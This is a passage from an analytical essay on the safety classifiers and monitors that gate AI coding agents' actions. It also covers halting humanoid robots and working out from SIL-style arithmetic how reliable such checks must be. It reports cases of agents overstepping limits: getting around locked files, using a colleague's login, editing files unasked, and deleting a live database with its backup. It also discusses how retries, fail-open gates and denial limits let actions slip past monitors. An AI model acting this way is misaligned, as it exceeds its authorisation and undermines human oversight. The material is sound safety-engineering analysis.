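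The standard also compares single decisions, but harm depends too on how many dangerous actions the agent attempts. Auto mode is meant to let agents work longer without interruption, and Anthropic reports that business customers who use it complete about 25 per cent more pull requests. On the August figures, an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions for as many to get through as when the testers did the approving. A 25 per cent increase in work is unlikely to cause that, but leaving several agents to run overnight might.

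Anthropic does not recommend auto mode for everything. In March it wrote that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and that it was no substitute for such review on high-stakes infrastructure. In August, when it made auto mode the default, it still advised users to check high-stakes production changes themselves, and it repeated the advice for sensitive operations in its November documentation. A team that already reviews its production changes carefully would need to compare the classifier with its own reviewers on its own kinds of change. The experiment with paid testers did not make that comparison.

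## Stopping a system: when a halt is safe and what happens if the classifier fails

A stop function has to leave the system in a safe state. Even a classifier that recognised every danger could fail to protect anyone if the halt itself caused harm. A safe state is usually easy to reach for a coding agent, because a command that never runs changes nothing, but it is much harder to reach for a robot that walks on two legs.

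### Machines that are safe without power, and one that falls

If a safety controller cuts the power to a conveyor or a fixed robot arm, the machine coasts or brakes to a standstill and stays there without energy or computation. The machinery standard EN 60204-1 distinguishes three kinds of stop. A Category 0 stop removes the power immediately. A Category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest under control, then removes it. A Category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control but leaves the power on.

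A walking humanoid robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone. Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this the fail-passive gap. Safety standards for machinery are written for machines that have a safe state they can hold without power or active control, which a walking humanoid lacks. To locate the gap, the researchers built a work cell in which a Unitree G1 humanoid carried a cube between two stations, with a light curtain (a row of light beams) across the open side. Certified components detected anyone who crossed the beams, triggered a stop and sent the command wirelessly, but the robot's own balancing software then had to bring it to a steady stand.

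In Siemens's reference design for an ordinary machine, two heavy-duty switches do that last step by cutting the power. The whole chain has a calculated rate of about seven dangerous failures per billion hours, which is low enough for SIL 3. In the humanoid, balancing software replaces the switches. No such rate exists for that software, so the whole chain has none either, however good its certified parts are.

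Ding and colleagues point out that braking too hard can tip the robot over, and that a robot told to stop with one foot in the air usually has to finish the step before it can stand still. It then needs working software to stay upright, so a fault after the stop can still bring it down. They tentatively compare the halt to a Category 1 stop, but a robot that needs power to remain standing fits the definition of Category 2 better. They leave the classification open until it is clear whether and when the power goes off.

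The slow halt also affects where people can safely stand. The researchers put the worst-case time from detection to standstill at about 1.1 seconds, most of it the robot's own stopping time. The standard for placing light curtains assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so the curtain would have to be at least 1.76 metres from the robot. That is more than the shorter side of the cell, even before allowing for the robot walking towards the person. The 1.1 seconds appears to include the measured wireless delay of up to 39 milliseconds rather than the link's configured limit of 192 milliseconds. Using the limit would increase the total to nearly 1.3 seconds and the distance to about 2 metres.

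In twelve trials, the researchers cut the robot's communications in four ways, and each time it came to a balanced stand within 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but twelve trials are too few to rule out rare failures, and the researchers left measurements of reliability and stopping distance to a later study.

### Predicting whether a stop will work

A robot that cannot always stop safely could use a monitor to detect when it can. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate, from the robot's current state, the chance that a fixed fallback controller could bring the robot to a stable standing posture without a fall, a collision or an overstrained joint. They call a state "unsafe" if a stop from it would probably fail.

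The researchers recorded runs of a fetch-and-carry task, loaded states from those runs into a simulator and triggered the fallback controller from each one. They labelled a state safe if the robot reached the standing posture and unsafe if it fell or hit something. Most states were safe and added little to the network's training, so after each round the researchers took more samples from the parts of the task where the network's errors were largest.

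After 17 rounds and 7,339 labelled states, the monitor recognised 87.9 per cent of unsafe states and 94.3 per cent of safe ones. Sampling evenly from the same number of runs gave slightly better results, 89.2 and 94.8 per cent, but took 12,564 states. The method therefore saves a good deal of simulation but does not make the monitor more accurate than the larger sample does.

Sun and colleagues tested the monitor on five real-robot runs that were not in its training data. It correctly classified 94.1 per cent of the unsafe states and 70 per cent of the safe ones. The labels for recorded runs came from simulated stops, so the test did not show that the physical robot would have stayed upright. States within a run also resemble one another, so five runs of one task are a small sample however many states they contain.

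It is also unclear what the robot should do when the monitor raises an alarm. Under the paper's rule, the fallback controller takes over when the estimated chance of a safe stop drops below a threshold. If the threshold is high, say 95 per cent, the robot stops while a safe stop is still likely. If it is low, an alarm means a stop would probably fail, and it might be better for the robot to continue to a steadier posture first. The researchers left connecting the monitor to the robot's controls for future work. They measured how many unsafe states the monitor recognised, but nobody has yet measured how many falls it would prevent.

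### Does 99 per cent accuracy satisfy SIL 2?

Sun and colleagues argue that a monitor with more than 99 per cent accuracy on unsafe states meets the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2, and therefore meets the prerequisites for real-world deployment. They base this claim on simulation results from the most cautious of six threshold settings.

| Test | Unsafe states missed | False alarms on safe states |
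|---|---|---|
| Simulation, most cautious setting | 0.62% | 37.95% |
| Simulation, least cautious setting | 18.48% | 1.14% |
| Simulation, high floor friction | 25.3% | 8.5% |
| Real robot, five runs | 5.9% | 30.0% |

A miss rate of 0.62 per cent, read as a probability of failure on demand, falls within the SIL 2 band for low-demand operation, but that band applies only to functions that have to act no more than once a year. The monitor's danger signals rose when the robot picked up or put down an object, which it does on every run. If the monitor had to act just once an hour, it would fail dangerously 0.0062 times per hour. That is about 6,200 times the upper limit for SIL 2 in high-demand operation, which is one dangerous failure per million hours.

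Even on the low-demand scale, the result does not hold when conditions change. The miss rate on the real robot would fit SIL 1 at best, and the rate on a high-friction floor is too high for any SIL. On such a floor, the robot's feet grip where they would normally slip a little, and the robot tips over them. This is a systematic failure, which would recur wherever the floor had too much grip.

The claim also treats the monitor as the whole safety function. A correct alarm is useless if the sensors, the computer or the fallback controller then fails. If the fallback controller failed in 2 per cent of stops, the whole function would fall short of the SIL 2 band even with a perfect monitor. A test score also cannot show that the developers followed the process that a SIL requires.

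Three of the monitor's developers also worked on the Siemens feasibility study, which appeared five months later and takes a sounder and far more cautious view. In it, Ding and colleagues write that such a monitor could reduce the remaining risk but, because it learns from data, does not by itself provide a failure rate that an assessor could certify.

### What happens after a coding agent is blocked

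The main difficulty with blocking a coding agent's action is what the agent does next. Anthropic tells the agent the reason for the block and instructs it to find a safer route and not to work around the decision. Codex gives its agent a similar instruction and adds that it should stop and ask the user if there is no safer route.

Both products limit how often this can happen. The table compares Anthropic's November 2026 documentation with OpenAI's description of Auto-review. A "turn" is the agent's work in response to one message.

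| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on denials | 3 in a row, or 20 in total | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| At the limit, with a user present | Claude Code asks the user to decide | Codex interrupts the turn |
| User's power to overrule | Approve a recently blocked action so that the agent may retry it | Approve one exact action for one retry, which the reviewer checks again |

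In March, auto mode ended an unattended run when it reached either limit. Anthropic called the limits a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing towards an unwanted result. According to the November documentation, the agent now keeps working at that point, although the blocked action still does not run. A few mistaken blocks therefore no longer end a long job, but an unattended agent can also keep trying to reach an unwanted result.

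A low miss rate on single actions is not enough if the agent can try again indefinitely, because each attempt is another chance for a miss. If a classifier missed 17 per cent of dangerous actions and its errors were independent, at least one of three attempts would get through 43 per cent of the time, and at least one of twenty 98 per cent of the time. These figures are probably too high, since real attempts are not independent and a classifier that blocks a command will probably block a close variant too.

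Mistaken blocks can also exhaust the limits. At auto mode's published false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, three independent false alarms in a row would have a probability of about one in 16 million. Three blocks in a row therefore nearly always result from either a real danger or a false alarm with a persistent cause, such as a company server that has not been identified to the classifier as trusted. Anthropic says that missing context of this kind usually explains repeated blocks. Isolated false alarms can still reach the limit of twenty total blocks, after about 5,000 harmless checks on average. Auto-review's rolling window avoids this buildup, but an agent could stay below its limit by spacing out dangerous requests. Under auto mode, the total would eventually reach twenty however far apart the blocks were.

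### When the classifier gives no answer

A classifier can also respond slowly, be unavailable or return unreadable output. A gate that blocks the action in these cases fails closed, and one that lets it through fails open.

Auto mode mostly fails closed. According to Anthropic's documentation, an action does not run if the classifier times out, is overloaded or gives an answer that the software cannot interpret. File reads and ordinary edits in the project folder continue because they never needed the classifier's approval. Auto-review also blocks the action after an error, a malformed answer or a timeout, according to *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a blog about Codex. OpenAI reports timeouts to the agent separately from denials and tells it that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe. Without that distinction, an agent might abandon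 a harmless plan because of a network fault.

If a conversation has grown too long for the classifier to read, auto mode can ask the user to decide. With no user to ask, the software used to abort the run, according to the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Error reference*, but now it only withholds the action. When Anthropic's servers perform the check, an unattended run ends with an error if ten responses in a row come back without a verdict. Yet an unattended agent can continue after twenty blocks. This is partly reasonable because a classifier that blocks actions is still working, but blocks are stronger evidence than missing verdicts that the agent itself is the problem.

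One check that fails open is the final review of work the main agent has delegated to a second agent. If the classifier is unavailable, the second agent's report still goes through, with a note advising the main agent to verify the work. This is less risky than letting a command run unchecked, because the second agent's individual actions have already been through the usual checks.

If a gate fails open, every dangerous action that arrives during an outage gets through. This matters more the better the classifier is. If outages affect 1 per cent of dangerous actions, a classifier that misses 17 per cent of the others would miss 17.8 per cent overall, which is only slightly more. A classifier that misses 0.1 per cent would miss 1.1 per cent, eleven times as many. Anyone who could overload a gate that fails open could also disable it. Failing closed avoids both problems, but an outage then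 holds up every agent that depends on the classifier, which is safe only if doing nothing is safe.

### Halting halfway

Stopping a job partway through may not be safe. Suppose an agent is moving a customer database to a new server. It shuts down the old copy, transfers the data and then tries to start the new one. If the gate blocks the last command, or the classifier goes offline at that moment, the customers have no service. The block and each earlier approval may all have been reasonable. Similarly, Ding and colleagues note that a robot interrupted while handling an object may leave it in an unknown position.

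Restarting can also do harm. According to Anthropic, if a connection breaks after the agent has finished part of a response, Claude Code keeps the completed part, runs any commands the agent had finished writing and continues from their results. It does not resend the whole request, because the same commands might then run twice. Running a command twice can be worse than a delay if the command charges a customer or deletes the oldest file in a folder.

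Auto mode's classifier prevents some jobs from being left partly done. When an agent joins several commands in one line, the classifier treats the line as a single action, so none of it runs without approval. A job can still stop partway if the agent issues the commands separately or if one of them fails while running. Database software prevents this with transactions, groups of changes that either all take effect or all have no effect. Work that spans several services seldom has that protection, but a team can make a job safe to interrupt, for example by keeping the old database running until the new one has passed its checks.

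### How false alarms make a system less safe

A false alarm that stops a single action is usually safe, though this is doubtful for a humanoid robot, which might fall each time it halts needlessly. With software agents, the harm comes mainly from how people respond to false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues found that frequent approval requests led Codex users to switch to full access, which removes the sandbox. Other users wrote overly broad exemptions. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which is enough to run almost any program.

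Those requests came from a system that asked people for approval, but a classifier that blocks too much could have the same effect. Vaughan (2026) reports that a July 2026 update to Auto-review's instructions made Auto-review treat ordinary uploads to private projects as data theft, and that OpenAI withdrew the update. Writing about a different tool, a model that reviews code for mistakes, OpenAI observes that defences often fail because they are too impractical to use.

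This changes how a developer should choose the threshold. Suppose a stricter setting leads users to switch off the check for a share *s* of the dangerous actions it would have checked, and the classifier misses a share *m* of the rest. The overall miss rate is then *s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*. In Anthropic's figures for real overeager actions, the first stage of auto mode alone, which is the stricter setting, missed 6.6 per cent. Both stages together missed 17 per cent but raised far fewer false alarms. If nobody switched off the two-stage version, the first stage alone would be safer only if *s* were below about 11 per cent. For the artificial data leaks, where the miss rates were 1.8 and 5.7 per cent, the limit would be about 4 per cent.

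Neither company has published a measurement of *s*, so we cannot tell from the calculation which setting is right. But 11 per cent seems plausible, given that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. The argument for a cautious threshold is stronger where users cannot turn off the check, or where one miss would be catastrophic. Even in those cases, people can move their work to a tool that has no check.

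Developers can also reduce false alarms without making the classifier more lenient overall. By default, auto mode trusts only the current project's folder and the servers already linked to it, so it may block an upload to the company's own storage. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* recommends listing the organisation's code repositories and main internal services first, which resolves the most common false alarms. OpenAI similarly advises Codex users who find that too many routine actions need review to adjust the sandbox to cover those actions, with narrow exceptions, before teaching the reviewer to approve more. Each addition still widens what the agent can do unchallenged, and an entry as broad as "python" would again allow too much.

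## Working out how reliable the classifier must be

Whether a classifier's miss rate of 17 per cent is acceptable depends on the system it is part of. That rate might be low enough for an agent that rarely attempts anything dangerous and works on files with daily backups, but it would be far too high for thousands of agents with access to one company's live systems. Safety engineers therefore start with the harm they want to prevent and work back to the reliability each component needs.

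### From a tolerable harm to a permitted miss rate

IEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2022) describes how to set the required reliability of a safety function for machinery and process plants. The required reliability depends on how severe the harm would be, how often the safety function is needed, how likely someone is to avoid or limit the harm, and how much risk is tolerable.

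The operator of a coding agent first names a harm specific enough that its occurrences can be counted, such as "an agent permanently deletes customer data", and then decides how often it may happen. The limit can't be zero, because any classifier that can miss would fail the test. In aviation, the agreed limit for a failure with minor effects, such as slightly more work for the crew, is one per 1,000 flight hours (Pai, 2025, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*). For a catastrophic failure, it is one per billion flight hours (Rabanser and colleagues). An operator of coding agents who has no such agreed figure should choose one before seeing the classifier's test results, because afterwards it will be tempting to accept whatever rate the classifier achieves.

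The operator then estimates how often the agent attempts something dangerous, and how often a miss would lead to the harm despite everything that comes after the classifier. A backup may restore the data, for example, or a colleague may notice the mistake in time. These quantities combine as

harm rate = demand rate × miss probability × probability that nothing later prevents the harm.

If *H* is the tolerable harm rate, *D* the demand rate and *c* the probability that nothing later prevents the harm, the highest permitted miss probability is

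*m* = *H* / (*D* × *c*).

Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* reproduces the IEC's formula for the hazard rate, which is the demand rate multiplied by the probability of failure on demand. The formula holds only if the safety function is sufficiently independent of whatever creates the demands. A classifier built on the same model as the agent may share the agent's misunderstandings, and would then miss a larger share of the agent's mistakes than of the mistakes in a general test.

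IEC applies this version to low-demand functions. For frequent demands, it equates the hazard rate with the function's dangerous failures per hour. That makes sense for a valve, because a stuck valve fails at the next demand, which will come soon, so accidents happen about as often as valves stick. A classifier misses a share of the demands rather than breaking and staying broken, so twice as many demands produce twice as many misses, and the demand rate stays in the calculation however high it is.

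Take an invented company whose agents perform 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is dangerous. That makes 100 demands a day. One miss in ten causes lasting harm, and the company will tolerate one such harm per 1,000 days. The permitted miss probability is

*m* = 0.001 / (100 × 0.1) = 0.0001,

or one dangerous action in 10,000. With auto mode's published miss rate of 17 per cent for real overeager actions, this company would suffer 1.7 lasting harms a day.

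It could also relax the requirement by improving something other than the classifier. If better backups meant that only one miss in 1,000 caused lasting harm, the permitted miss probability would rise to 0.01. But a later safeguard should count only if it would survive the action. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) cites an incident in which an agent in the coding tool Cursor erased the live database of PocketOS along with a backup on the same storage volume, so that backup gave no protection against the deletion.

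Real sessions give a rough idea of how often damage lasts. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 coding-agent sessions and label episodes where a developer objected to what the agent had done. In 1,372 episodes the agent had damaged the project or another system, and in 11 of these, about 1 in 125, the damage was hard to reverse. In 91 per cent of the cases where the logs showed how a problem ended, the agent fixed it only after the developer complained. The 1-in-125 ratio may therefore not hold for agents that run overnight, when there may be no developer to complain.

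### Per agent or for the whole fleet

At a miss probability of 0.0001, the hypothetical company's classifier lets through 0.01 dangerous actions a day. The SIL band depends on the number of hours used to convert this figure to an hourly rate.

| Unit | Dangerous actions let through per hour | SIL band for frequent demands |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 0.0004 | None; 40 times the upper limit for SIL 1 |
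| Each of 5,000 agents, running day and night | 0.00000008 | SIL 3 |
| Each of 5,000 agents, doing the same work in eight hours a day | 0.00000025 | SIL 2 |

The classifier, the agents and the harm are the same in every row, so anyone who chooses the unit after doing the calculation can also choose the grade. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that an assessor must specify the unit as part of the claim, because failures per task, per conversation and per hour are not interchangeable.

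Whether to set the limit per agent or for the whole fleet should depend on who would suffer the harm. If all 5,000 agents can reach the same customer database, its owner is exposed to all of them and needs a limit for the fleet. If each agent works for a different customer on separate data, each customer can reasonably consider only its own agent, though the provider will still have to deal with harms from the whole fleet. If the company doubles the number of agents and each does as much work as before, a fixed limit for the fleet halves the permitted miss probability to 0.00005, whereas a limit per agent leaves it unchanged and lets the total harm double.

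Retries raise a similar problem. Suppose a blocked agent always tries the same deletion two more times in different forms. The company can count this as one demand and keep the probability of missing any of the three attempts within 0.0001, which allows about 0.000033 per attempt if the errors are independent. Or it can count three demands, which triples the demand rate and lowers the limit per attempt to the same 0.000033. Both methods are sound, but counting demands by episode and misses by attempt makes the classifier look three times safer than it is.

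### An aircraft that must not miss a sign

Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, works through the whole derivation for a neural network on an aircraft. A forward-facing camera films the ground as the aircraft taxies, and the network looks for "No Entry" signs so that the system can warn a distracted crew. An earlier safety assessment classed a failed warning as minor because the pilots remain the main safeguard. A fault tree, which divides a permitted failure rate among the parts that could cause the failure, gave missed signs a share of 0.0004 per flight. An aircraft encounters two signs on an average flight, so the limit is half that, or 0.0002. Pai states this limit per taxi operation but applies it to one sign at a time.

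The network gets twelve images to find the sign in. That number depends on the aircraft's top taxiing speed of about 15 metres per second, its braking power, a pilot reaction time of three seconds and a detection range of 85 metres. Reacting and braking take about 66 of those metres, leaving about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the twelve images, so it takes seven failures to miss one.

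If the network misses each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of missing the sign follows the binomial distribution:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12.

C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of twelve. For *p* = 0.1, the chance of exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.000047. Adding the terms for eight to twelve misses brings the total to 0.00005, a quarter of the limit. The total reaches the limit of 0.0002 when *p* is about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.

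A network that misses the sign in one image in ten can therefore be part of a system that misses fewer than one sign in 5,000, but only if its errors are independent. Twelve images taken within about a second show the same sign in the same light. If glare or dirt makes the network miss the sign in either all twelve images or none, the chance of missing it is 0.1, 500 times the limit.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but defends assuming that they are as a way to set the requirements, not to show that a finished system meets them. Testers would have to check the system on realistic sequences, against both the limit per sign and the limit per image. That is the right test, but the need for it undermines Pai's further claim that the derived requirements meet the safety limit "by construction". Suppose a network never detects one kind of sign, which makes up 1 in 1,000 of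 those it meets, and is perfect on the rest. Its miss rate per image is 0.001, a hundredth of what Pai allows, yet it misses five times as many signs as the limit allows. The limit per image is useful to the people training the network, but meeting it does not show that the network detects enough signs to keep the aircraft safe.

A German study of driverless freight trains also relies on detection channels failing independently. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) calculate that obstacle detection using only cameras could stay below one dangerous failure per ten million hours, the upper limit for SIL 3, at speeds up to 120 kilometres an hour. Their design has three modules with two channels each, and fog could well make several channels fail together.

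### Estimating how often an agent attempts something dangerous

The demand rate is usually the least certain part of the calculation. An operator can look for it in records of real use, but these mostly contain what somebody noticed. Tang and colleagues found 11 cases of lasting damage, about one in 1,900 sessions, and easily reversed damage at a rate of one in 15. Both figures leave out dangerous actions that a permission prompt had already stopped and damage that the developer repaired without comment, so neither is a demand rate. The count of 11 is also sensitive to labelling errors. The model's severity labels matched those of human experts only 64 per cent of the time, and if just 1 in 1,000 of the episodes it labelled as causing only wasted effort or lost trust had really caused lasting damage, the count would more than double.

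OpenAI has monitored its own coding agents on a much larger scale. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, OpenAI's monitor examined tens of millions of records of agents' work over five months. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing it, and none at the highest level. Even with only 20 million records, that would be about one moderate alert per 20,000 records. But each record can contain many actions, and the figure leaves out any problems the monitor missed.

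Artificial tests produce far higher rates. In *SNARE* (2026), agents went beyond their instructions on 19.51 per cent of harmless tasks, in scenarios that the researchers had designed to provoke this. Small changes in wording can greatly affect the rate. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Claude Code never overstepped when the scenarios stated what the user had authorised, but did so in 17.1 per cent of the same scenarios once the researchers removed that statement.

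Tests like these identify ways an agent can misbehave, but a long list of such ways does not imply a high demand rate. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM programs, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred such faults would prevent one failure every fifty years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

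Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, try to bring tests closer to real use. They cut off a recorded session between a developer and a coding agent partway through, and the model under test continues as the agent for up to three exchanges. A second model, the auditor, plays the developer and supplies the results of the agent's commands, while steering the work towards a chosen situation. Other models judge only what the tested model does after the cut. Lim and Neo ran 900 audits, using 100 public sessions, three situations and three models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra).

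| Situation | Behaviour counted | Audits in which it occurred, by model |
|---|---|---|
| The user's login fails and a colleague's is within reach | Using the colleague's login | 1 to 6 in 100 |
| The user asks only questions | Changing files anyway | 6 to 31 in 100 |
| The file that needs editing is locked | Getting around the lock | 87 to 94 in 100 |
| The file is locked, and a written rule forbids editing it or unlocking it | Getting around the lock | 0, 0 and 13 in 100 |

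The audits look realistic. A judging model compared the continued sessions and their originals with other real sessions, and picked each as the more realistic about equally often (42 and 43 per cent of the time). It picked scenarios the auditor had built from scratch 29 per cent of the time. The counts are less reliable. A person who reviewed 30 audits agreed with the judges on every login and lock case the reviewer could decide, but on only seven of ten cases about questions, because the judge counted edits to comments and documents and the reviewer did not. In some audits the agent never came across the colleague's login, so the rate for agents that do find one is probably higher.

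A more basic limit is that each rate describes what an agent does once a situation has arisen. To get a demand rate, an operator also needs to know how often it arises:

demand rate = sum over all situations of (how often the situation arises × how often the agent then acts dangerously).

Suppose the invented company's agents meet a locked file 100 times a day, and getting around the lock counts as dangerous. Based on the audits, this situation would produce about 90 demands a day without a written rule. With a rule, it would produce 13 for the most defiant model and few or none for the other two. Writing the rule would therefore relax the requirement on the classifier at least sevenfold for these demands, with almost no effort. The company would have to get the figure of 100 from its own logs, because the auditor created the situations on purpose.

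Forecasting a new model's failure rate adds further error. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replayed recent ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model and counted how often it misbehaved. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. The model used its web browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had run a search, 35.2 times per 100,000 instead of the predicted 1.7. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the test system and the live one, which engineers can reduce. But they note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million.

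An error in the estimated demand rate changes the required miss probability by the same factor. If the true rate is five times the estimate, the invented company needs a miss probability of 0.00002 instead of 0.0001, and if it is 21 times the estimate, about 0.000005. A cautious operator would use the upper end of the plausible range and revise the estimate using evidence from real use.

The number of blocks is poor evidence of a classifier's reliability. At auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, the company's classifier would block about 4,000 harmless actions a day and at most 100 dangerous ones. Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false alarms alone would produce that figure if a typical session had about 26 checks. Someone has to examine a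 sample of the blocked actions to find out how many were dangerous, and a sample of the approved ones to find out what the classifier missed.

### Separate limits for small and large harms

So far the invented company has tolerated one lasting harm per 1,000 days regardless of severity, but real harms vary widely. Anthropic grades severity from 0 to 10. A 0 is a fully reversible change, such as overwriting a scratch file, a 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company. In one incident at Anthropic, auto mode blocked commands that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Allowing those commands would have been much worse than allowing the deletion of a stray branch.

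Setting a separate limit for each level of severity prevents a large reduction in trivial losses from offsetting a higher risk of disaster, which could happen if the operator weighted each harm by its severity and limited only the total. The next table divides the company's 100 daily demands by severity, again with invented figures. As before, ten of them would cause lasting harm if the classifier missed them all.

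| Severity | Demands per day | Chance that a miss causes lasting harm | Tolerated harms | Permitted miss probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: an afternoon's work lost | 90 | 0.05 | 1 in 10 days | 0.022 |
| Serious: live data lost | 9 | 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 days | 0.00022 |
| Grave: company-wide, irreversible | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 days | 0.00001 |

Two classifiers could both miss 2 per cent of dangerous actions overall but differ in the harms they allow. The first misses only minor ones, two a day, and only just meets all three limits. The second misses 2 per cent at every level of harm. It meets the limit for minor harms but allows a serious one every 11 days and a grave one every 50. Because the overall miss rate is the same for both, the company needs to measure the rate separately for each level.

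Severity also has to mean the size of the harm, not how badly the agent behaved. Lim and Neo use one scale for how far an agent exceeded its instructions and another for the consequences. An agent that renames a test file against an explicit order has exceeded its instructions further than one that misreads a vague request and deletes a customer's records, but it has done far less damage.

The limit for grave harms is too strict to confirm with a test of ordinary size. For actions that could cause such harms, removing the agent's access or blocking the action with a fixed rule may be more realistic than looking for a better classifier.

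### A limit on false alarms

A classifier that blocked everything would meet every limit in the table, so the operator also has to limit false alarms. The calculation has the same form, with the interruptions that people will tolerate in place of harms:

permitted false-alarm rate = tolerated interruptions / (harmless actions × share of false alarms that need a person).

Suppose the company's staff can deal with 100 interruptions a day, and agents find another route after 19 out of 20 false alarms, so only 1 in 20 needs a person. With a million harmless actions a day, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate is 100 / (1,000,000 × 0.05), or 0.2 per cent. Auto mode's published rate of 0.4 per cent would produce 200 interruptions a day, twice the limit. If every false alarm needed a person, the acceptable rate would drop to 0.01 per cent. The company can therefore use a more cautious classifier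 if its agents recover well from mistaken blocks.

The classifier has to meet both limits at the same threshold. On Anthropic's published figures, auto mode would meet neither limit for this company, whether it used the first stage alone or both stages together. If no threshold satisfies both limits, the company has to reduce the number of dangerous attempts, make misses easier to reverse, or accept more harm.

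Requiring several checks to agree can reduce missed obstacles but increase false alarms. In the design by Peleska and colleagues, the train goes to its safe state unless all three modules give consistent results. If each module wrongly reported an obstacle 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the train would stop needlessly about 3 per cent of the time. Pai leaves false alarms to later work and concedes that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic.

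For a machine that can hurt someone by stopping, needless halts also count towards the tolerable harm rate:

total harm rate = harm from misses + needless halts per hour × chance that a halt causes harm.

Suppose the owner of a walking robot will tolerate one injury per 10,000 hours. If the robot halts needlessly once an hour and one halt in 10,000 injures somebody, false alarms alone reach that limit, and the owner could not accept any injuries from misses.

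## How much testing it takes to show that the requirement is met

The invented company needs a classifier that misses no more than one dangerous action in 10,000. If a supplier's classifier stopped all 1,000 dangerous actions in a test, that would be weak evidence that it meets the requirement. A classifier that misses one in 1,000, ten times the company's limit, would have a 37 per cent chance of stopping them all too.

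### The zero-failure rule

If a classifier misses each dangerous action with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it will stop *n* dangerous actions in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers commonly choose *n* so that this probability is at most 5 per cent. A classifier whose miss probability is *p* or worse would then pass no more than one such test in twenty. Statisticians call this 95 per cent confidence that the miss probability is below *p*, though it is not a 95 per cent chance that this particular classifier meets the limit. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

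*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. Harmless actions do not count towards *n*, however many the test contains.

The table applies the rule to the upper PFD limit of each SIL on the low-demand scale. The last two columns give the test size needed if the testers accept one or two misses.

| Miss probability to rule out | Upper limit of | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
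|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | SIL 1 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 0.01 | SIL 2 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.001 | SIL 3 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| 0.0001 | SIL 4 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives rounded versions of the no-miss figures and, for 99 per cent confidence, replaces the 3 in the rule with 4.6. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 with figures ten times higher, such as 300 demands at SIL 1 instead of 30. Three hundred demands without a failure show that the PFD is below 0.01, the strict end of the SIL 1 band, while 30 show only that it is below 0.1, the lenient end.

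Before they start, testers have to decide how many misses to accept. Suppose a team plans a test of 29 actions but extends it to 46 after seeing one miss. A classifier right at the 10 per cent limit would pass this two-step procedure about 7 per cent of the time, rather than 5 per cent.

A classifier also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. In a test of 29,956 dangerous actions with no misses allowed, a classifier with a true miss probability of 0.00005, half the limit, would fail 78 per cent of the time. One with a miss probability of 0.00001 would still fail about a quarter of the time.

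### Confidence limits on the published rates

The same arithmetic gives a range of miss rates consistent with each published result. The next table compares these ranges with 10 per cent, the upper PFD limit for SIL 1, for three of Anthropic's tests and the university stress test by Ji and colleagues.

| Dangerous actions tested | Missed | Observed rate | 95% interval | Against 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
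| Real overeager actions | 9 of 52 | 17% | 8% to 30% | Undecided |
| Artificial data leaks | 57 of 1,000 | 5.7% | 4% to 7% | Below |
| Obvious commands in permission requests | 116 of 1,053 | 11% | 9% to 13% | Undecided |
| Unauthorised actions after ambiguous requests | 115 of 142 | 81% | 74% to 87% | Above |

With 52 overeager actions, the test could have shown a miss rate below the SIL 1 limit of 10 per cent only if the classifier had missed at most one. It missed nine, so the true rate for actions of this kind could be anywhere from slightly below that limit to three times as high. The interval for ambiguous requests is probably too narrow, because the agent often attempted several actions in response to one request, and the classifier's errors on those actions were probably related.

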